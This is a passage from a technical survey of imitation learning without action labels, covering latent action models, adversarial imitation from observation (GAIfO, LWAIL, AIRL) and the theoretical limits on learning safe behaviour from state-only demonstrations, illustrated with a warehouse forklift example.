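The code has to be small, because otherwise h could store the entire second frame in it and f would only have to copy that frame out. A small code forces h to summarise what changed between the frames. If only the expert moves in the video, the most compact summary is usually the expert's action.

In the second stage, the inverse model labels the whole video collection with codes, and a policy learns to predict the code from the current frame. The third stage uses a small set of recordings with real actions to train a decoder, which translates codes into actions. For the forklift, code 1 might stand for driving forwards and code 2 for turning left. The numbering is arbitrary until the decoder maps it to the forklift's controls. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* describes translating codes into actions as a remaining challenge. Genie, a model that generates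 video, avoids this step by using latent actions only to control the generated scene.

### Why moving backgrounds get into the code

A ceiling camera also shows other trucks, people on foot and swinging doors. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested how such movement affects latent actions. They collected 5,000 demonstrations for each of four simulated bodies, including a cheetah and a humanoid. Then they played videos behind the bodies, shook the camera and changed the bodies' colours. Ordinary cloning with all the true actions could still recover the expert's performance, so any shortfall came from the latent actions.

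LAPO did worse than cloning the few labeled demonstrations. Nikulin and colleagues made several changes, including a far larger code and a forward model that no longer had to predict every pixel. These changes improved the quality of the latent actions eightfold, as measured by how well a linear model could predict the true actions from the code. The resulting policy did about twice as well as LAPO's but only slightly better than cloning. The larger code contained the action along with a great deal of background.

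A few true actions recovered much of the lost performance. The researchers used the labels for about 2.5% of the data while training the latent action model itself, instead of saving them for the decoder. The policy's score rose about fourfold, to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is cloning with every true action. The labels helped less when transferring to a new body. When the model trained on video of three bodies and then had to control a fourth, it did no better than a policy cloned from scratch on the fourth body's labelled demonstrations.

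Clutter affects an inverse dynamics model less if the model is trained on real actions. As *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) explains, moving clouds do not help such a model predict the action, so it learns to ignore them. Nikulin and colleagues confirmed this by trying to reconstruct the original images from what each model had retained. They could recover the backgrounds from the latent action models but not from the inverse dynamics model. With few labels, however, the inverse dynamics model made more mistakes on unfamiliar backgrounds.

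Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, worked out why the background gets in. They analysed a simplified case in which both models are linear and each new frame is a sum:

o′ = o + q + ε

The term q is the change caused by the action, and ε is the change in the background. The forward model receives o but not o′, so it can get information about the next background only from the code. Any information about ε in the code reduces the prediction error. Lee and colleagues prove that if the background varies in every direction of the observation space, every solution with the lowest possible error has a code that depends on the next background. More video would not help, because the training objective itself rewards this dependence. Since the code is small, information about the background also takes up room needed for the action.

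They found the same leak in a larger, non-linear model trained on video of real robots. Using pairs of videos that showed two different robots making the same movement, they gave the inverse model a first frame from one video and a second frame from the other. They then gave the forward model that first frame and the resulting code. If the code had held only the movement, the forward model would have predicted the first robot in its new position. Instead, it predicted a frame resembling the second robot.

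According to their analysis, several known remedies work because they make the code depend less on the background. Researchers can feed the models image features that are less sensitive to clutter, have the code predict true actions or an estimate of how the pixels moved, or compute the code from one view of a scene and use it to predict another view. Fechner and colleagues found a simpler remedy that needs no action labels to train the latent action model. They used existing software to outline the agent in each frame and counted prediction errors only inside the outline. This raised the policy's score from 8% to 36% of the expert's on the same family of simulated bodies, with an easier set of distractions. A model that used true action labels in training reached 57%.

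The stage at which a method removes the background matters for safety. A person walking across the aisle moves independently of the truck, so Lee and colleagues would count that person as background. Their analysis assumes that the expert's actions do not depend on the background, but a careful driver brakes for people. The code should leave the pedestrian out, because the pedestrian's step is not the driver's action, but the pedestrian must still be in the policy's input. Fechner and colleagues' method allows this, since it excludes the background from the error calculation and leaves the input frames whole. Image features that suppress everything except the truck could remove what the overseer was responding to.

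### When unlabelled video determines the action

Two theorems give conditions under which latent actions match the real ones. Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, studies a version of LAPO with a penalty on randomness in the codes. There are finitely many actions, at least as many codes, unlimited video, and no randomness in how the next frame follows from the present frame and the action. The theorem has four further assumptions:

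- For each action, the next frame changes continuously with the present one.
- Different actions in the same situation always have different effects.
- The situations in which the expert takes a given action form a single connected region.
- For any two actions, these regions meet somewhere.

Under the first two assumptions, each action in each situation receives a single code. The third ensures that a code stands for the same action in every situation, so code 1 cannot mean "left" in one aisle and "right" in another. The fourth ensures that no two actions share a code. Codes and actions therefore match one to one, and a few labelled examples can show which action each code stands for.

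The brake test that leaves no trace violates the second assumption. The fourth can fail if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Lachapelle notes that a forward model may then be able to predict the next frame from the present one alone, without the code, so the inverse model can give every action the same code. Suppose the overseer always brakes hard when somebody is close and never otherwise, and the recordings contain no borderline cases. The theorem then does not guarantee that hard braking gets its own code.

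If the world is random, observing a single expert is not enough to recover the actions. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a video in which a television keeps changing channel. The video could show a faulty set or one that somebody out of view is controlling with a remote. But if the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others, and the viewers can affect the set only through the remote, somebody must be pressing buttons.

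Schur's theorem applies this reasoning to recordings that carry the name of the demonstrator e but no actions. In each situation o, the odds of the next observation are a mixture:

p(o′ | o, e) = Σ p(o′ | o, a) πₑ(a | o), summed over the actions a.

Each action has the same effects for every demonstrator, and demonstrators differ only in how often they take each action. The method picks the split of the data into effects and proportions that makes the effects least spread out. Schur proves that this recovers the true effects and every demonstrator's policy, but not which name belongs to which action. If the effects also vary continuously across a connected space of observations, a small amount of labelled data is enough to identify the names for all observations.

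The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The number of actions must be known, and there must be at least as many demonstrators as actions. No action's effect can be a blend of the other actions' effects. A demonstrator's identity can affect what happens next only through the action, so the theorem would not apply if the careful drivers also had the newer trucks. The demonstrators' habits must also differ enough.

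With only two actions, "enough" means that one demonstrator always takes the first action and another always takes the second. Suppose the overseer tests the brake on 90% of starts and the least careful driver on 10%, and that 77% of the overseer's starts and 53% of the driver's are smooth. The method would return the least spread-out explanation, which is that tested starts are smooth 77% of the time and untested ones 53%, so the overseer always tests and the driver never does. The true figures are 80% and 50%, but both explanations fit the recordings equally well.

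Adding demonstrators does not help distinguish two actions that have identical effects. Schur shows that the method can then recover only their combined probability. For example, watching a hundred drivers with different habits would not reveal a brake test that leaves no trace.

### An action label does not give a purpose

An inverse dynamics model does not require information about anyone's goals. *EVO-WAM* (2026) trains one on failed robot runs as well as successful ones, because a failed run still shows which commands go with which movements. The model can label the actions in a mistake as accurately as those in a success, and a policy cloned from the labels will copy both unless someone filters the data.

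Developers of computer-use agents have found that inferred actions are more useful when accompanied by a written reason for each step. Song and colleagues tested three existing AI models with different versions of worked examples from tutorial videos. Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate was 19.0% without examples and 18.4% with video frames alone. Adding the inferred actions raised it to 20.1%, and adding the written reasons raised it to 22.0%. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet also improved with the actions, and improved further with the reasons.

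However, Gemini wrote these reasons, not the people in the videos. *VideoAgentTrek* similarly used GPT-5 to write a short statement of intent before every action, based on the action, the screens before and after it, and a transcript of what the presenter said within about a minute of it. The transcript is evidence of the presenter's intent, because people who make tutorials often explain what they are doing. When the presenter is silent, GPT-5 makes a plausible guess based on what it learned from other people's explanations, much as BCO's guess about the brake depends on the learner's own practice.

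A better score shows that the written reasons help an agent finish tasks, but they could help even if they weren't the presenter's own reasons. The overseer's log has no narration, so any reason a language model wrote for the detour to the loading bay would be a guess.

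## Matching the expert's state transitions by trial and error

A learner can also imitate an expert without labels for the expert's actions. It tries actions of its own, compares the resulting transitions with the expert's, and changes its policy until the two look alike. Most such methods make the comparison with a *discriminator*, a classifier trained to tell the expert's data from the learner's. Researchers call this *adversarial imitation* because the policy improves by producing transitions that the discriminator misclassifies as the expert's.

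### One loop, with actions or without

Ho and Ermon introduced GAIL in 2016. They borrowed the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake images and another tries to spot them. In GAIL, the policy takes the place of the forger. The discriminator D receives a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1, close to 0 if the pair looks like the expert's and close to 1 if it looks like the learner's. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, give the objective as

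min over π, max over D: Eₗ[log D(s, a)] + Eₑ[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

Here Eₗ is an average over the learner's data and Eₑ is an average over the expert's. D learns to raise the sum by classifying the pairs correctly, and the policy π learns to lower it by producing pairs that D misclassifies as the expert's. The last term rewards the policy's randomness, H(π), with weight λ. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in more than 80% of their successful experiments.

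Without the expert's actions, nobody can calculate the second average. GAIfO, the method that Torabi and colleagues propose, replaces the action with the next state and drops the term for randomness:

min over π, max over D: Eₗ[log D(s, s′)] + Eₑ[log(1 − D(s, s′))]

Training then repeats four steps:

1. The learner follows its current policy, which is random at first, and records its transitions.
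2. The discriminator trains on these transitions and on the expert's.
3. Each of the learner's transitions earns a reward of −log D(s, s′).
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that it earns more reward.

A transition that the discriminator D scores at 0.9, meaning it is almost certainly the learner's, gets a reward of 0.11. One scored at 0.1 gets 2.30. The reinforcement learning algorithm still uses the learner's actions, which are always available, but the discriminator ignores them.

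Suppose that the overseer takes the longer route to the loading bay on 80% of trips and the learner on 50%, and that both reach the fork equally often. For a given policy, the best possible discriminator outputs the learner's share of each transition:

D(s, s′) = μₗ(s, s′) / [μₗ(s, s′) + μₑ(s, s′)]

Turning onto the longer route therefore scores 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.38 and earns a reward of 0.96. The shorter one scores 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.71 and earns 0.34, so the learner shifts towards the longer route. If it overshoots and takes the longer route 95% of the time, that route earns 0.61 and the shorter one 1.61, so the learner shifts back. At 80% both routes earn 0.69, and the learner has no reason to change. Because the reward changes with the learner's behaviour, it can be used for training but isn't a lasting description of what the overseer wants.

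### What a perfect match guarantees

With the best discriminator for each policy, GAIfO's objective equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's distributions of state transitions. This divergence is a symmetric variant of the KL divergence and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If some policy can match the expert and the learner reaches the optimum, it makes every transition exactly as often as the expert, and the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere.

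Torabi and colleagues also prove that using inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward for transitions, then training a policy on that reward, gives the same transition frequencies as directly minimising a suitable distance between the learner's frequencies and the expert's. GAIfO can therefore skip inferring a reward.

Equal frequencies matter because a policy's expected total reward depends on nothing else, provided that the reward r depends only on transitions:

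expected total reward = [1 / (1 − γ)] Σ μ(s, s′) r(s, s′), summed over all transitions

If μ is the same for the learner and the expert, they earn the same total under every such reward. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee required a list of the features the reward might depend on, but this result requires neither that list nor knowledge of the reward. A learner that matches the overseer's μ will deliver as many pallets, drive as far and enter the forbidden aisle as rarely as the overseer does.

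The guarantee doesn't cover a reward for testing the brakes if the test doesn't show up in the log. Torabi and colleagues accept this limit because they want the learner to have the same effect on its environment as the expert, even if it takes different actions.

A real demonstration contains a finite number of transitions, so the discriminator must be chosen carefully. If the ceiling camera recorded positions to the millimetre, two logs of the same driver would hardly ever contain the same transition. A discriminator with unlimited capacity could memorise one log and distinguish it perfectly from the other. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* proves a version of this with an example in which one candidate policy is identical to the expert and another is wrong. An unlimited discriminator scores both as equally unlike the expert unless the number of samples grows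 as a power of the number of possible observations.

The discriminator therefore has to come from a limited set of functions, but one that is too limited may miss a difference that matters. In *MobILE*, each discriminator assigns a number to each state, and training looks for the one whose average differs most between learner and expert. If the set includes the expert's true cost function, the largest difference found is an upper bound on how much worse the learner does per step, apart from sampling error. If the overseer keeps a metre away from pedestrians and no function in the set responds to that distance, the bound doesn't cover that behaviour.

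Matching frequencies also takes more expert samples than copying actions. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, prove that the number of expert samples must grow as 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated shortfall in reward, even if the learner can experiment without limit. In their example, the expert spends only slightly more time in a good state than in a bad one, so the learner needs many samples to find out which state the expert favours. If the samples included actions, and the expert always took the same action in the same state, the number would grow only as 1/ε, so halving the shortfall would take twice as many samples instead of four times as many.

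### From GAIfO to a current method

Torabi and colleagues tested GAIfO on simulated pendulums and walking robots, scoring each method on a scale where random behaviour is 0 and the expert is 1. GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL, which was given the expert's actions, and in most tasks far better than two earlier methods that were not given them.

One of these was BCO, the labelling method described earlier. It kept a double pendulum upright very well but failed to swing up a pendulum, which takes several correct actions in a row. The researchers suspect that its errors compounded. GAIfO keeps practising with its own policy, so it makes mistakes during training and can learn to recover from them. The other method, time-contrastive networks, rewards the learner for being in the same state as the expert at the same moment. It failed at walking and hopping, where a learner half a stride behind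 the expert may still be moving well. GAIfO compares how often transitions occur, regardless of when they occur.

In a second set of tests, the learner saw only images. The discriminator received three successive frames, because a single frame does not show speed. GAIfO performed worse than the expert but as well as a learner trained on the true reward from the same images. The shortfall was therefore probably due to the images, which did not show the full state, rather than to the missing actions.

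The Jensen–Shannon divergence in GAIfO's objective equals log 2 whenever two distributions do not overlap, however far apart they are. A truck that always drives ten centimetres to the left of the overseer's track therefore gets the same value as one that drives ten metres to the left. Real discriminators reduce this problem because they are imperfect, but many later methods use the *Wasserstein distance* instead. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

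The Wasserstein distance requires a measure of how far apart two states are. In most earlier methods this was the straight-line distance between the numbers that describe the states, and it can mislead. Two trucks on opposite sides of a rack may be a metre apart, yet reaching one position from the other takes a long drive. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, fix this with a method they call LWAIL. First, the learner collects 10,000 transitions by acting at random. From these, without using the actions, it learns to predict how often it would pass through a state s₊ if it started in s and headed for a goal z:

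V(s, s₊, z) = φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊)

The useful part is φ(s), a list of numbers that describes s by where it can lead. States with similar prospects get similar lists, so the two sides of the rack end up far apart. LWAIL then freezes φ and trains a discriminator f on the described states:

min over π, max over f: Eₗ[f(φ(s), φ(s′))] − Eₑ[f(φ(s), φ(s′))]

The function f may change by no more than the distance between its inputs, so the largest possible difference equals the Wasserstein distance. The policy earns more reward where f is low. The rest of the loop is the same as GAIfO's.

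Yang and colleagues gave each method one demonstration and a million steps of practice on four simulated robots. On their scale, 0 is roughly random behaviour and 100 is a good expert.

| | Expert's actions used | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | Ant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | – | 113.2 | 88.4 | 106.8 | 117.0 | 106.4 |
| LWAIL | no | 108.8 | 90.4 | 106.5 | 90.5 | 99.1 |
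| LWAIL without φ | no | 108.3 | 86.0 | 62.4 | 40.7 | 74.4 |
| DIFO | no | 98.5 | 78.6 | 99.4 | 93.5 | 92.5 |
| GAIfO | no | 58.7 | 29.8 | 52.7 | 13.0 | 38.6 |
| BCO | no | 21.3 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 25.3 | 12.9 |
| GAIL | yes | 7.8 | −0.3 | 2.1 | −2.0 | 1.9 |

LWAIL had the highest average score of the 15 methods compared, and DIFO, another state-only method, came second. The learned distance mattered most in mazes, where walls make straight-line distance misleading. When the researchers slightly changed the starting position in a medium-sized maze, LWAIL scored 143, and the same method without φ scored −17.

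We can learn little from these scores about the value of recorded actions. GAIL had strictly more information than GAIfO and did far worse, so in this test the training algorithm mattered more than the information. A high score also doesn't prove that a learner matched the expert closely. Two other state-only methods scored about 130 on Ant, well above both LWAIL and the expert. A learner that outscores the expert by that much has found a better way of walking, so it probably hasn't reproduced the expert's transitions.

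LWAIL's theory assumes a nearly deterministic environment. Adding moderate random noise to the learner's actions lowered its average score only from 96 to 92, but heavy noise lowered the average to 46 and the score on Ant to −13.

### Which lever raises the forks

The policy has to choose actions, but the discriminator scores only the transitions that result. Suppose the log shows the overseer's forks rising by a metre. The discriminator gives a high reward to any learner whose forks rise by a metre, but the reward doesn't identify which lever raises them, so a learner that doesn't already know has to try the levers to find out.

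Suppose a forklift has A levers and only one raises the forks. A learner with a log of the expert's actions would pull the right lever the first time. If it has only a log of states, it must try the levers one by one, which takes (A + 1) / 2 tries on average, or 5.5 for ten levers. Another thousand recordings of the forks rising would not reduce this number, because each one shows the same good transition.

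This is a simple *bandit problem* (named after slot machines), in which a learner repeatedly chooses which lever to pull and learns only from the results. The proof in *MobILE* uses a harder version, in which the results are noisy. Each lever produces a number from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and an average of Δ for the expert's lever or 0 for any other. From unlimited recordings of the expert's results, the learner can determine Δ exactly, but not which lever the expert pulled. To tell an average of Δ from an average of 0, the learner must pull a lever about 1/Δ² times, and it may have to do this for most of the levers.

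*MobILE* proves that, for any learning algorithm, some arrangement of the A levers makes the learner's total shortfall against the expert over T tries at least √(AT) / 16. The average shortfall per try is then at least √(A/T) / 16, so the number of tries needed to keep it below a fixed level grows at least in proportion to the number of levers.

When the expert's actions are recorded, the number of possible actions matters much less. For a task with H steps, S states and A possible actions, behavioural cloning from N demonstrations falls short of the expert by at most about H²√(S ln A / N). Going from 16 possible actions to 1,024 multiplies A by 64 but ln A by only 2.5. *MobILE* calls this an exponential gap between the two kinds of imitation. The gap compares the learner's own tries, which grow with A, to the expert's demonstrations, which grow with ln A. This arguably understates the difference,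 because cloning needs no tries at all, and no number of state-only demonstrations can replace the tries.

### How much a state-only demonstration is worth

A state-only demonstration can still save a learner a great deal of trial and error. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* compares a learner that has one with a reinforcement learner that has none. For example, if a warehouse aisle forks 20 times on the way to the loading bays, there are 2²⁰ bays, or just over a million. The learner gets only a noisy measure of how good a bay is, and only on arrival. Without a demonstration, it can do little except try the bays. In the worst case, it needs about 1.5 million trips to have more than a two-thirds chance of naming a bay whose expected cost is within 0.1 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1.

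Now suppose the learner has the log of one trip by an expert who drives to the best bay. At the first fork, the learner turns left and checks whether its new position matches the log. If it doesn't, the expert must have turned right. The learner goes back to the start, drives to the second fork and repeats the test. It needs at most two trips per fork, or 40 in total, and never has to measure how good a bay is.

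The proof relies on favourable conditions: the expert is optimal, actions are deterministic, there are only two actions, and the learner can recognise each position and return to the start. If the expert had driven to a poor bay, the learner would have ended up there too. According to the paper, this family of problems was also designed to make the gap large.

The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. A record of the expert's states helps the learner far more than no record, because it shows where to go, but less than a record that also includes the actions, which show how to get there. With the actions, the learner in this warehouse could repeat the expert's 20 turns.

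Moulin and colleagues study a learner that cannot experiment at all, in environments where the probability of the next state is a linear function of d known features of the state and action. The learner observes only features that reveal nothing about the expert's actions. Their example has two states, one good and one bad. With unlimited demonstrations, the learner knows exactly how much time the expert spends in each state, and therefore which one to aim for, but not which action leads there.

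Moulin and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, there is an environment and an expert for which the learner needs on the order of dH²/ε² interactions with the environment. Here H = 1 / (1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count; for γ = 0.99 it is 100. The bound holds even with unlimited expert data, so without interaction, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy in every such environment from the expert's states alone. An algorithm might still succeed in a particular environment, especially if it already knows how the controls work. Moulin and colleagues also give an algorithm whose number of interactions grows as 1/ε², the slowest growth the bound allows, although it grows faster with d and H than the bound does. For a broader class of environments, *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) lists learning from state-only demonstrations as an open problem.

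When the expert's actions are recorded, demonstrations can substitute for interaction. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, also prove a lower bound for this case, and theirs shrinks exponentially as the number of demonstrations grows. Interaction can still help, however. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) constructs environments in which the expert always avoids certain states, so the recordings contain no actions for those states, and proves a limit on every algorithm that learns from the recordings alone.

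### Trying unsafe actions to learn safe behaviour

These results pose a problem for teaching a machine caution by observation. The learner can see from the log which states a careful driver passes through, but to find out how to reach them, it may have to try actions a careful driver would avoid.

Suppose one of the ten levers drops the load. A learner that pulls the levers in random order until the forks rise will drop a load half the time, however many harmless levers there are, because it is equally likely to reach the dangerous lever before or after the right one. With three dangerous levers, it will drop at least one load 75% of the time. If it has to work out ten such controls, each with one dangerous option, it will almost certainly cause at least one accident (1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%). The learner can't identify the dangerous lever from the overseer's log, because the overseer never pulls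 it. A discriminator penalises the learner for dropping a load, since nothing like it appears in the demonstration, but usually only after the load has fallen.

The algorithms with the best guarantees deliberately try unfamiliar actions. The learner in *MobILE* trains two forward models and receives a bonus for actions on which their predictions disagree. A large bonus cancels the discriminator's penalty for leaving the expert's states. In the paper's experiments, learners without the bonus took longer to match the expert or never did. The algorithm of Moulin and colleagues plans as if a poorly explored action might lead to an imaginary "heaven" state, which gives the maximum reward forever. FAIL, the algorithm in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, learns one time step at a time and picks its actions at each step completely at random.

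GAIfO and LWAIL add no such bonus, but they start from a random policy and need a lot of practice. The LWAIL experiments used a million steps, which would be about 28 hours of driving at ten actions a second, and the driving in the first hours would look nothing like the overseer's.

Neither guarantee limits the damage a learner does while it trains. The one in *MobILE* covers the best policy the learner tries, and equal transition frequencies describe the policy after training, so a learner could wreck several racks and still satisfy both.

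### Simulators, old logs and a few labelled actions

All the lower bounds on interaction assume that the learner starts without knowing the dynamics. If it can learn elsewhere what the controls do, it has less to find out by experiment. In the bound that Li and colleagues prove for their own algorithm, the number of interactions grows with the logarithm of the number of dynamics models that the learner still considers possible. This logarithm would be zero for a learner that knew the true model, because only one candidate would remain.

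The obvious remedy is to train in a simulator, where a forklift can drop loads without hurting anyone. Every experiment in this section was run in one. But the simulator has to predict the results of the learner's mistakes accurately, as well as those of the overseer's driving. If it makes sharp turns with a raised load look safe, the learner may take them in the real warehouse. Checking the simulator against the overseer's log won't reveal this error, because the overseer never turns that way. The learner in *MobILE* builds its own simulator from experience and improves its policy inside it. It needed fewer real steps than GAIL or GAIfO, but it still had to try unfamiliar actions in the real environment to make the model accurate.

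Existing data can also replace experiments if they record actions. Logs of ordinary drivers that include their lever and pedal movements would show what each control does, even if those drivers were less careful than the overseer. BCO's random practice in a safe place serves the same purpose. LWAIL also starts from 10,000 random transitions, but it uses only the states, which help the learner judge how far it is from the expert's states. The learner still has to discover which actions lead there.

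Seeing a few of the overseer's actions would help most. One labelled lift solves the ten-lever problem, whereas more watching does not. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* considers an expert who will take over for one step from any state the learner reaches, while the learner sees the resulting state but not the action. This removes one source of error, but the number of trips in the guarantee still grows in proportion to the number of actions.

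Old logs and a few labels are most useful for manoeuvres that happen often. If the overseer once stopped a loaded truck on a wet ramp, the position log shows how quickly the truck slowed down, but there may be no labelled recording of anyone braking in those conditions. In that case, the learner has to rely on a simulation of wet ramps or practise the stop.

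## Where adversarial imitation misses the expert's goal

When adversarial imitation succeeds completely, the learner makes every transition as often as the expert does. When it falls short, the learner can miss the purpose of the expert's behaviour in several ways. After training, the discriminator is a poor guide to the goal. The formula that turns its output into a reward can favour long or short runs regardless of what the expert did. The discriminator may distinguish the expert from the learner by something irrelevant, such as the lighting. And if the learner can't do what the expert does, the behaviour that matches the expert's most closely may fail at the task.

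All four problems also occur when the discriminator sees the expert's actions. Without those actions, the discriminator may rely more on irrelevant features, and the best-known way of extracting a reward from it is unavailable. But not seeing the actions can help a learner that can't match the expert.

### A discriminator is not a lasting reward

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward because it outputs 0.5 for every state and action once the learner matches the expert. GAIfO's discriminator likewise ends up outputting 0.5 for every transition, so each one earns the same reward, −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. A second learner trained on this reward would have no reason to prefer delivering a pallet to driving in circles.

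Stopping the training earlier doesn't help. In the earlier example, the overseer takes the longer route to the loading bay on 80% of trips, and a learner that takes it on 95% earns more for the shorter one. That corrects this learner, but a new learner trained on the same rewards would take the shorter route every time. In general, the log-odds that a transition came from the expert are

log[(1 − D) / D] = log[μₑ(s, s′) / μₗ(s, s′)]

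and the learner's occupancy μₗ affects them as much as the expert's.

In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) tested this on the simulated runner HalfCheetah. They trained a learner with GAIL and saved the discriminator every five iterations. They also trained a policy from scratch on the true reward and kept its data from every stage, from stumbling to running well. The discriminators from the end of GAIL's training gave the stumbling a higher reward than the good running. After many rounds of training on near-expert behaviour, they could no longer identify a beginner's, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

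Han and colleagues nevertheless made good use of a trained discriminator. They trained a simulated car on four demonstrations of driving to a goal about 14 metres away. They kept the discriminator's log-odds as a reward and used it, together with an estimate of future reward, to plan the car's route as it drove. The planner handled far more random starting positions in a 40-metre square than a policy trained with GAIL did, although it planned at most 3 metres ahead. The discriminator's output evidently contained some information about where the expert was heading. But the car used it with the same planner and goal as in training, which is an easier test than teaching a new learner from scratch.

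### Separating the reward from the learner

Fu and colleagues' own method, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), builds the learner's policy into the discriminator. If an output near 1 again means the learner, the discriminator is

D(s, a, s′) = π(a | s) / [exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)]

The learner's policy π is known, so training adjusts only f. When the learner matches the expert perfectly, the discriminator still outputs 0.5 everywhere, which now requires exp f to equal the expert's probability of each action. At the fork, f would be log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for the longer route and log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for the shorter one, so f still distinguishes the routes even though the discriminator outputs 0.5 for both.

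This makes f usable as a reward, but only in the warehouse where the learner trained. If the loading bay is on the left during training, f is high for turning left, and it stays high for turning left after the managers move the bay to the right.

The underlying difficulty is *reward shaping*. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Over a long run, the additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which the driver can't affect, so behaviour in one environment can't be used to tell whether a recovered reward contains them. They become harmful when the reward attaches them to actions and the environment changes. For example, a bonus for "left" that stood for getting closer to the bay no longer cancels when left leads somewhere else.

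AIRL deals with this by splitting f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h absorbs the shaping, and g, which depends only on the current state, is the reward to keep. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and the expert is optimal for that reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. The environment must also be *decomposable*, meaning that every pair of states is linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

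A warehouse laid out like a chessboard shows why the last condition matters. Suppose the truck must move to a neighbouring square at every step, alternating between black and white. Every route then visits the two colours equally often, give or take a square, so adding a bonus on black squares and a matching penalty on white ones would not change the best route. The demonstrations therefore can't rule out such a bonus. If the truck could stand still, it could spend more time on one colour than the other, and an expert that never waited on a black square to keep collecting the bonus would show that there was none.

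In a small random environment with 16 states, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward. When Fu and colleagues changed the dynamics, a policy trained on that reward was optimal, whereas one trained on a reward that also depended on actions did little better than chance. They then tried two larger tests:

- **A maze.** During training, the way to the goal led round the left side of a wall. In the test it led round the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that depended on actions encouraged the old path, which was now blocked.
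- **A damaged robot.** The researchers shrank and disabled two legs of the four-legged Ant after it had learned to run. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward crawled forwards on the other two legs and scored 130. The policy that GAIL had learned on the intact robot scored −59 and didn't move forward at all. Training on the true reward gave 316.

Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance. On HalfCheetah, with no change between training and test, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with one that could depend on actions. The expert scored 1,811.

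AIRL's "state-only" reward still requires demonstrations that include the expert's actions. To classify an expert step, its discriminator has to calculate π(a | s) for the action the expert took, so it can't run on a ceiling camera's log unless something else first fills in the actions. Han and colleagues avoid this by using the log-odds of a discriminator that takes only state transitions as input. But without the policy in the formula, those log-odds go to zero everywhere when the learner matches the expert perfectly. AIRL's remedy for GAIL's discriminator, which fails as a reward even with the expert's actions, is therefore available only when those actions are known.

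### A dispute over AIRL

Later researchers often found that AIRL imitated poorly and that its rewards transferred poorly, and some thought its conditions were too idealised. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defends AIRL, attributing much of the trouble to the reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an efficient algorithm that gives the learner a bonus for random actions. AIRL came close to the expert on four simulated robots when it used SAC and updated the policy several times for each discriminator update. But Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bonus adds an unwanted term to the recovered reward, which depends on how random the policy's next action is. That randomness depends on the environment. For example, the overseer has one obvious move in a narrow aisle and several in an open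 yard. They therefore recommend recovering the reward with PPO, a standard algorithm without the bonus, and then using SAC to train a new policy on that reward in other environments. In three maze transfers and two with the Ant, this combination did nearly as well as training on the true reward, while using SAC to recover the reward worked badly.

*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* is harder to reconcile with this defence, because Luo, Cao and Yu also used PPO. They varied the gravity for four simulated robots, trained new policies on rewards recovered under normal gravity, and checked whether the learned and true rewards agreed on which updates were improvements. State-only AIRL's reward agreed with the true reward on only 29% to 61% of updates, depending on the robot. This may be because the true rewards in such benchmarks usually include a penalty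 for effort, which depends on the action and so violates AIRL's assumption.

Luo, Cao and Yu's own method averages the rewards from discriminators saved throughout training, so that some of them can still detect a beginner's mistakes. It also removes information about the next state from the discriminator's input, to stop the reward from depending on the dynamics. Its reward agreed with the true reward on 91% to 94% of updates. However, the method needs the expert's actions, and its second step would make little sense for GAIfO, whose discriminator takes the next state as an input, though the averaging would be easier to carry over.

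Zhang and colleagues also revise the theory. They give an example with three states in which every state is linked to every other but, they argue, AIRL still can't recover the reward. The system leaves the middle state for either end at random and never leaves an end. They propose a different condition:

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

Here P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the optimal policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. Roughly, the system must not have two separate places where it can get stuck permanently. The new condition can't replace the old one, because it excludes their example but not the chessboard warehouse, where the truck never gets stuck and the bonus on black squares still can't be detected.

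### Rewards for staying alive and for ending early

A discriminator's output has to be converted into a reward, and there are three common ways of doing it:

- −log D is never negative. GAIfO uses this form.
- log(1 − D) is never positive.
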